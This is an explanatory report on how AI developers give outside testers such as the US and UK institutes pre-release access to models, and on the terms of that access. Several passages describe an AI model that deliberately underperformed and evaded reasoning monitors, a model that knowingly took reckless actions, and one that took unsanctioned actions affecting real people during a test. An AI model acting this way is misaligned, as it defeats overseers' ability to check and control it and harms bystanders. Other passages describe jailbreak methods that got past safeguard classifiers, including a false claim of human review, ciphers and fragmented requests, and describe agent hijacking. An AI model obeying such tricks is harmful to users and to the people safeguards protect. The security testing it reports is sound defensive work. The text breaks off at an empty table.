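# Voluntary early access to AI models for outside testers: who gets it and on what terms

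## How outsiders test a model before its release

Voluntary early access means that an AI developer lets chosen outsiders test a model before the public can use it. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The outsiders include government institutes, private evaluators, individual experts and academics. No general law in the United States or the United Kingdom requires developers to give them access, so developers largely decide who gets it, when, and with what tools. Official texts often use the term "pre-deployment access", which means the same as "pre-release access".

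Two government bodies do much of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also called the AI Safety Institute, until February 2025.

### One model, from training to release

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single model, is detailed enough to show where outsiders take part in testing.

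Anthropic first trained the model on web text, other public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, then turned it into an assistant through post-training. Throughout, the company saved checkpoints (it calls them snapshots), which are copies of the model at a given moment. A checkpoint is the earliest version an outsider could test. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations, on several checkpoints, and based the final risk judgment on the release candidates and the trends they had seen during training.

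Several outside groups examined the model before launch. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested its knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute tested its hacking abilities and, separately, the strength of its safeguards. METR, an organization that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, received a pre-release checkpoint and ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded, partly from a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer."

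These results went into Anthropic's risk assessment, on which a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners without those filters. From that day, any researcher could test Fable 5 in the form the public uses. This is the last stage at which outsiders can get access, and the only one that requires no special permission.

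### Levels of access

A tester's conclusions depend heavily on how much access the developer gives. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three broad grades. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full one. Most outside evaluations today are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but black-box access varies a good deal in practice.

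The shallowest form of access is the public product, either a chat application or a paid service. Testing it shows how the model behaves toward ordinary users with its filters on, but much less about what the model could do with them off. Usage limits can also keep testers from running enough trials for sound statistics. Any danger they find is already in a product the public is using.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a tester's own software send prompts and collect the answers in bulk. Customers can buy API access after release, but testers who want it earlier need the developer to grant it. Bulk access makes repeated trials practical, but testers still can't try everything a user might type, so the results depend on their skill at elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out what a model can do.

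Giving outsiders an early checkpoint allows more time for testing, but the results may be less accurate because the model may change before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the definition of "sufficiently similar" to the final model as an open scientific question. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. It ran some of its weapons tests on an earlier version and never compared that version directly with the final one, because it expected the relevant abilities to be about the same.

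That earlier version was also a reduced-safeguard model, meaning the developer had removed or weakened its refusals or filters. Evaluators often call such a model "helpful-only." They want one because they can't tell from a refusal whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent. In one Anthropic trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the helpful-only version while three others had only the internet, and outside experts graded their plans for a novel chemical weapon. Anthropic reported a significant advantage for the chemists who had the model, although a comparison group of three is small. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, which Anthropic judged too slight a problem to affect its conclusions.

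Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce before they answer. A tester who can read all of it can better judge whether a model is unable to do a task or is holding back. How useful this is varies by model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

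At a deeper level of access, a developer can let testers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses. The deepest level is access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. With full access to them, a tester can follow the model's internal activity as it works. Anthropic's own analysts did this with Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. A tester with only prompts and answers would have seen the actions but had to guess whether the model was aware of this. Such white-box work carries the greatest risk of theft, since a tester may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, but the developer does not have to hand over the weights file. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer the same tools through an interface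 on its own servers or invite the testers on site.

The time testers get matters as much as the depth of their access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. The UK institute plans its work in three tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A standard tier includes some manual work and also takes one to two weeks. An intensive tier takes several weeks and can include trials with human participants, like the one with the chemists. A week is enough for the first tier and perhaps a hurried version of the second.

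Testers and developers disagree about how much access is enough. The AI Security Institute wants both the helpful-only model and the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the developer's technical staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for open-ended tests, but recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary." Its worry about leaks is reasonable, but the developer usually decides what information is necessary. In its report on Mythos 5, METR reached a probable conclusion from a small amount of information and asked for more.

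### Dangerous capabilities and bias

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A realistic attempt would be dangerous, so testers often set a harmless task that requires similar skills. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical engineered strain of rice blast, a crop fungus. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs beat all the pairs with specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. The sample was very small, and the graders could only estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic still treated the exercise as its strongest sign that the model might substitute for scarce expertise. It judged, with much less confidence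 than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 fell below Anthropic's danger threshold, and it put the new biology filters on Fable 5.

Bias testing checks whether a model treats or portrays groups of people differently without good reason. A tester might submit the same job application several hundred times, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the model's scores for names common in different ethnic groups. This requires many queries and careful statistics, but not a helpful-only model or access to the model's weights.

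The two kinds of testing therefore depend on early access to different degrees. If a model can help build a weapon, it is most useful to find out before release, while the developer can still add filters, restrict the release or cancel it. Anthropic restricted the release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had grown so much, and supplied it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

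If a developer changes a model because of what testers find, the changed version needs testing too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which early access helped to find a weakness in the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had repaired the weakness before launch, but the UK institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

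The job-application test, by contrast, works well after release, and in one respect better than before it, because a model's behavior depends partly on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened. It largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the system prompt of its claude.ai application and left changes in training to future models. A researcher testing only a bare checkpoint, without that prompt, would have measured behavior that the application's users never saw, and the same could happen in a bias audit.

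Early access still helps bias testers, because employers may start building hiring tools on a model within a week of its release, and a developer can fix a bias more easily before they do. But the self-harm case suggests that a finding in the last weeks before launch may come too late to change the training and lead to a superficial fix instead. To influence training, bias testers would need checkpoints earlier than most outsiders now get them.

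### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The present arrangements grew out of three sets of public promises. In July 2023 seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems." Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system misbehave. The testing was to draw on "independent domain experts" and give significant attention to risks including biological threats, cyber threats and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination." PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

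The July promises were narrower than their wording suggests, applying only to models more powerful overall than any then released. Under a second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), a company had to apply the promises only to models stronger than its own best one. Another July promise was in tension with deep outside testing, because it committed companies to protecting unreleased weights by limiting access to people "whose job function requires it." An outside tester could qualify only if the company chose to interpret that phrase to include them.

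Governments and companies discussed outside testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Britain also launched its institute. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, governments recognized "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken." The statement says the tests should cover national security, public safety and significant societal harms, and that testers should carry them out "before and after those models are deployed." This is the clearest statement on timing in any of the three sets, but it assigns the task mainly to governments, and no company promised in it to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

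Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the third set of commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024. The policy archive AGORA keeps the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate," and the text gives independent evaluators and home governments as examples of evaluators. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors," such as civil society and academics, take part in assessing risks. Read literally, this second commitment allows a company to involve no outsiders as long as it says so.

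In the Washington commitments of July 2023, bias was one of the things red-teamers were supposed to look for. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" and address societal risks in a separate promise to prioritize research. Developers can still invite bias testers in early, but they no longer promise to have anyone red-team for bias.

None of the three texts includes a penalty, and events in 2026 showed that access can easily lapse. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. The US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute but has since withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing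 of AI models* (2026).

### What the parties sign

A particular test usually takes place under a more specific document, such as a memorandum of understanding. This is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and courts usually cannot enforce it. The US institute has used memoranda with developers, and the two institutes have one with each other for joint testing. A memorandum can set expectations about early access, but a tester who loses access will seldom have a legal remedy.

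A research agreement sets out the terms of a defined piece of joint work, including who supplies the model and computing power, who does which part, who owns the results and when they may be published. Parties often write it as a binding contract, which either side can enforce. A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. For example, the AI Security Institute calls its newer arrangement with Google DeepMind a "research MOU," which combines the names of a research agreement and a memorandum of understanding. Whether anyone has a duty to provide a model depends on the document's wording.

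A nondisclosure agreement is a contract to keep information secret. It typically binds the tester but gives no right to test anything. Charnock and colleagues list such agreements among the safeguards that could make developers more willing to open their models further, since a careless tester could reveal developers' secrets. The agreement can also cover the tester's own findings if it defines confidential information broadly enough. Contracts with private evaluators may add publication review, which lets the developer read the findings, and sometimes approve them, before anyone else sees them.

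## The US institute's agreements with developers, 2024 to 2026

The US institute gets early access through memoranda of understanding. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, a few months after NIST set it up in 2024, and NIST announced three more agreements in May 2026. Over those two years its testers gained deeper access to the models and found flaws that the companies fixed. In June 2026, the press reported that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews.

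### The 2024 memoranda

According to NIST's announcement of August 29, 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on ways to measure models' capabilities and risks, and to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

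The announcement summarizes the memoranda without reproducing their text, and it omits most of the terms that determine how valuable early access is. NIST did not define a major new model, give a minimum period for testing, or mention versions with weakened safeguards. It also did not explain whether a company could review the institute's findings before publication, or what would happen if a company launched a model without handing it over first. Later practice has answered a few of these questions. For example, the first model on which the institute published results was an upgrade of an existing one, so upgrades can evidently count as major.

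Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding and contrasted them with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed the same week. The bill would have set safety rules for the largest models, with penalties for breaking them, but the governor later vetoed it. OpenAI had written to California lawmakers with its concerns about the bill. On the day of the NIST announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level," which Jackson took as a dig at the state. A voluntary federal arrangement seems to have appealed to OpenAI, at least, partly as an alternative to a state law with penalties.

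### The joint tests of late 2024

Within two months, the US and UK institutes were testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Both models are long obsolete, but NIST's public summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, show in some detail what government testers did with early access.

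The two institutes ran separate tests and published the results together. Both examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Sonnet they also tested the safeguards. Some tests were sets of questions, which another model usually graded and a person then checked. In others, the model worked as an agent, operating a virtual computer with software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the models work. For o1, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute on hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped on biology.

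The testers gave the same tasks to models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The main numerical results were as follows.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
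| UK: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, share solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks, share solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks, share solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are tiny. Sonnet's 32.5% on the US hacking test represents 13 of 40 challenges, one fewer than the best older model solved. NIST warned that the smaller differences could fall within the margin of error. On the same test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. This was the only area where NIST saw new ability.

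The comparison models' scores also call for caution, because they changed between the two exercises. On the UK's apprentice-level tasks, none of the four Anthropic and OpenAI models later compared with o1 scored above 36% in the Sonnet test, but one of them reached 46% in the o1 test. The best score among the four on the machine-learning test fell from 57% to 49%. Chance or changes in the software that testers built around the models could explain these differences. The results support the rough conclusion that neither Sonnet nor o1 was much more capable than the models already available to the public, but they don't support a ranking.

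On multiple-choice questions about biology research, the upgraded Sonnet did about as well as older models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. When the US institute gave it software for analyzing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. Tools also helped o1, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testers who didn't provide tools would have underestimated both models. The UK institute also ran biology tests but chose not to publish its findings.

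To test Sonnet's safeguards, the US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In most cases they worked. The UK institute added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes an appendix on the automated grader, itself a language model, that the US institute built to judge the answers. NIST pointed out that other developers' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections around a model. Anthropic had the findings before it released the upgraded Sonnet, but NIST's summary does not mention any change the company made in response.

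NIST said that testers had access for "a limited period" in both exercises, but did not give the number of days. It called the findings preliminary, partly because more time and resources could have widened their scope. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had problems using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. NIST made no claims about how any other version of o1 would perform, including the public release if OpenAI had fixed the problems by then. Anthropic and the UK institute have since had to weigh the same difficulty with testing early versions.

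The developers received the government's findings before release, but the public received them four weeks after release for Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave better evidence that the access was valuable when both described security flaws that government testers had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US institute found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user and can use websites where the user has logged in. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other sites.

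At first the testers thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections in the product blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so the agent follows them instead of the user's. The combined attack got past OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

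Early access only partly explains this success. According to OpenAI, the institute used its early access to learn how the system was built and attacked the released version later, so users were exposed for a time. Early access presumably made the later attack easier to devise, but the case is better evidence for the value of a continuing relationship between developer and tester than for the value of testing before launch.

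Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) comes closer to showing what early access can do. The two institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They found that a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get a request past the classifiers entirely. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and split harmful text into fragments that each looked harmless. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its defenses instead of patching one flaw. The testers also built software that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it worked on almost any request.

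Anthropic attributed much of this to the depth of the access. The testers had models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defenses. They also had details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they tested, which showed them immediately whether a new attempt was closer to getting through. At critical times they were in touch with the company every day. The 2024 Sonnet exercise had shown that the safeguards were weak, and with this kind of access the testers could also help the company rebuild them.

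Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. Anthropic did not separate what the US institute found from what its British partner found, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed two weeks later and credited the institute for the improvements, but it referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Still, companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own defenses, and the descriptions are specific. A larger limitation is that neither company mentioned a flaw it had decided not to fix, so if there were any, the public would not learn of them from these posts.

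### A narrower purpose and more developers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the institute's new name and mandate in June 2025, before the companies published these accounts. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that neither would limit innovators any longer.

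The institute kept its voluntary agreements. Its model testing was now to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; bias was not listed. Lutnick also gave the institute the job of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and helping to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

The institute's rhetoric changed more than its testing did. The new mandate made official the narrower focus of the 2024 joint tests, which had already concentrated on hacking, biology and software. NIST had originally announced research "across a range of risk areas," which left room for other subjects, but neither of the two tests the institute published covered any.

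On May 5, 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements for testing before and after release and for joint research. NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told reporters that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs," according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The 2024 and 2026 announcements together cover five companies. Neither includes Amazon or Meta, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023.

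NIST also gave the first count of the institute's evaluations. The institute had completed more than 40, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this total directly after a sentence covering tests before release, tests after release and "other research," and did not say how many were of each kind. It named none of the models and gave no results. The disclosure does show that the institute had done far more testing than it had described in public, and that it had seen some models well before any launch.

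The terms have moved toward national security in other ways. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's statement had assigned the institute to lead unclassified evaluations. Testers from across the government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its original members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

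This gives the institute skills that its small staff could hardly match, particularly for judging whether a model's advice on weapons or hacking would work. A developer that lets the institute test a model with its safeguards off may also be showing the armed forces and the intelligence agencies what the model can do. The purposes NIST listed for the agreements include a "clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities but not informing the public.

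### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow") that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out President Trump's June executive order on AI and security. The report said the institute would continue testing models and sharing the results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article, which relied on unnamed sources.

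According to Gizmodo, the instruction to pause came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute over responsibilities. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and some others in the administration thought the executive order was assigning a new group to do what the institute already did.

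Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and valued the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. Both institute reports he cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

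The pause did not cover everything. On July 17 the institute published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model. The testers judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Z.ai had already released the model's weights, so the institute needed neither early access nor an agreement with the company, and had no promise of confidentiality to consider. On November 24 the institute asked for public comments on draft testing guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

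These two publications show that the institute has kept publishing on methods and that it published on at least one foreign model after the order to pause. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that the institute has stopped publishing its research. The institute does seem to have stopped publishing reports on the models that American developers share with it, which are the only reports that depend on the agreements. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

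The institute has also become less secure within the government. In April 2026 a new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, lost the job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. If that is right, the order to stop publishing came from one of the institute's own managers.

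Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Either is possible, and secrecy about the results makes it hard for outsiders to tell which is happening.

By October the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page of the same name lists nearly the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." They still include voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations.

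### How far the agreements work

The case for the agreements is that they have produced results without a law compelling developers to take part. Government testers found ways to take over a user's session and to defeat a leading company's safeguards, and the companies fixed the flaws. The number of developers has grown from two to five, and access has expanded from a limited look at a finished model to work with unreleased models and with safeguards switched off. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits the institute with consistently rigorous evaluations despite underinvestment, and with earning the trust of industry and government.

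But the known successes all involve flaws that a developer would fix promptly whoever reported them, because a company that sells an agent does not want strangers to hijack it. The harder case is a finding that goes against the developer's interests, such as a dangerous ability that calls for months of delay. Neither company's post describes postponing or cancelling a release because of what the institute found. The agreements, as NIST describes them, give the institute no power to stop a launch.

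The power to block a product might not improve the testing, because a developer might share less with an agency that had it, and the openness that Anthropic described would be harder to sustain. The institute's advice can also influence developers without legal force, since a company that ignored a serious government warning would take a considerable risk if something went wrong. That pressure is strongest when people outside the company can learn of the warning, which the halt to public reports has made less likely.

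The institute also has a small budget and no basis in statute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the institute in law, says it needs close to $100 million. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also calls for a stronger institute and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI has an interest here, since it wants a single national regime for frontier safety, much as Altman did in 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that funding alone may not be enough. No statute sets out the institute's responsibilities, including the agreements with developers, so a bigger budget might not give it the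 authority to carry them out. The events of 2026 support this concern, since White House officials were able to stop the reports with an instruction and no law prevented them.

A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, which justifies some secrecy but not complete silence. In 2024 the UK institute withheld its biology findings, but both institutes published their scores on hacking and software in summaries that would have been of little use to a criminal. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House cyber office also declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the separate review framework of 2026, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. As long as the pause lasts, a customer who wants to know what the US institute found in a new American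 model has to rely mainly on what the developer puts in its system card.

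## The UK institute's access and its dependence on American companies

The British institute was testing unreleased American models before its US counterpart had agreements with any developer, and has a far larger budget. But it has no legal right to see any of these models. Most of the models it wants to test belong to companies in the United States, so its access depends on what those companies agree to and, as the events of September 2026 showed, on what the White House will allow.

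### From Bletchley to the first tests

In June 2023, five months before the summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the close of the summit, he said governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. But the summit's written statement on testing did not commit any company to a date, so the institute initially had little to rely on beyond Sunak's account of what the companies had agreed to.

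Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Only London-based Google DeepMind had come close, by letting it test Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Anthropic overcame this practical difficulty within two months. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. His objection was harder to answer, because better testing in London would not have changed his view of whom an American company should deal with.

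Anthropic, a Californian company, gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching the model in June 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that August that the institute had tested the model and shared the results with the US institute. A partnership agreement the two institutes had signed in April allowed this. The US institute got its results this way because it did not yet have its own agreements with developers.

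The institute seems to have run this test without a formal access agreement. The British government published none in 2024, and the memorandum Anthropic mentioned was between the two institutes and could not bind a company. MeriTalk described the US memoranda of August 2024 as the first official agreement between government and industry to advance AI safety, though the site covers American government and its description may not have taken Britain into account. The institute probably signed a confidentiality agreement, because a company would be unlikely to show outsiders an unreleased model without one. But such an agreement would not have entitled the institute to test the next model.

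The informal arrangement caused few problems at first. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was also taking part, and the two institutes had jointly tested its o1 model and Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet.

### The memoranda of 2025

The government began publishing memoranda of understanding with developers in February 2025. Ministers announced the first, with Anthropic, on the day they renamed the institute and removed bias from its remit. OpenAI signed one in July and Google DeepMind in December.

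The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are mostly about using AI in public services and the wider economy, and deal with testing only briefly. Anthropic agreed to keep studying models' capabilities and security risks with the institute. OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with the institute and to research risks with it. Both memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

Google DeepMind went into more detail. Alongside a general memorandum with the government, it signed the "research MOU" with the institute, under which the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas, and they publish joint work. One of the agreed subjects is how to monitor a model's written reasoning. This access is useful for research, much of which can be done with a model already on sale. The agreement does not entitle the institute to see the next Gemini before customers do.

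None of these documents settles what matters most to a pre-release tester, such as how many days the institute gets, whether it can have a version without safeguards, or what happens if a company doesn't provide a model. In practice, companies have sometimes given much more than they promised. By the summer of 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines a test in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. That access is close to the depth the institute had been asking developers for, but a company can stop providing it without breaking any written promise.

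### A model withheld in September 2026

The US government had already shown that summer that it could cut off foreign users. According to Kelly, in June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using either model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, attributes the restrictions to the Commerce Department's concern that users could bypass the models' guardrails. By July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

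On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. The company wrote in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones.

As with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two names refer to one model, which Anthropic also supplies to vetted users with looser safeguards. British testers could therefore use the public version from release day. They lost access before launch and access to the version with looser safeguards, which matters a great deal to a body that tests models' hacking abilities.

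A government tester also had good reason to examine the model. Anthropic rated its cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in recent cyber tests had made it less certain. METR, an outside tester, did examine the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was still low.

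The institute lost less than it might have by not having Mythos 5.1 before launch, because it could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests on the model anyway. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident with Mythos 5 and could resume most of its testing only at the end of September. It could still have run other tests, and in the same week it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, Jones notes, OpenAI classifies as having a "critical" level of cyber capability.

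On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Until then, the affair had looked like one company's decision. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Sean Cairncross, who leads that office, had also helped to halt the US institute's public reports in June. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25, and the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

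Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The coverage does not establish that the companies withheld these models too. Kelly (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic declined to submit, but the article's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes only a possibility, and neither company had answered the outlet's questions when the article was published. The evidence for each of that autumn's models follows.

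| Model | Release in 2026 | Early access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
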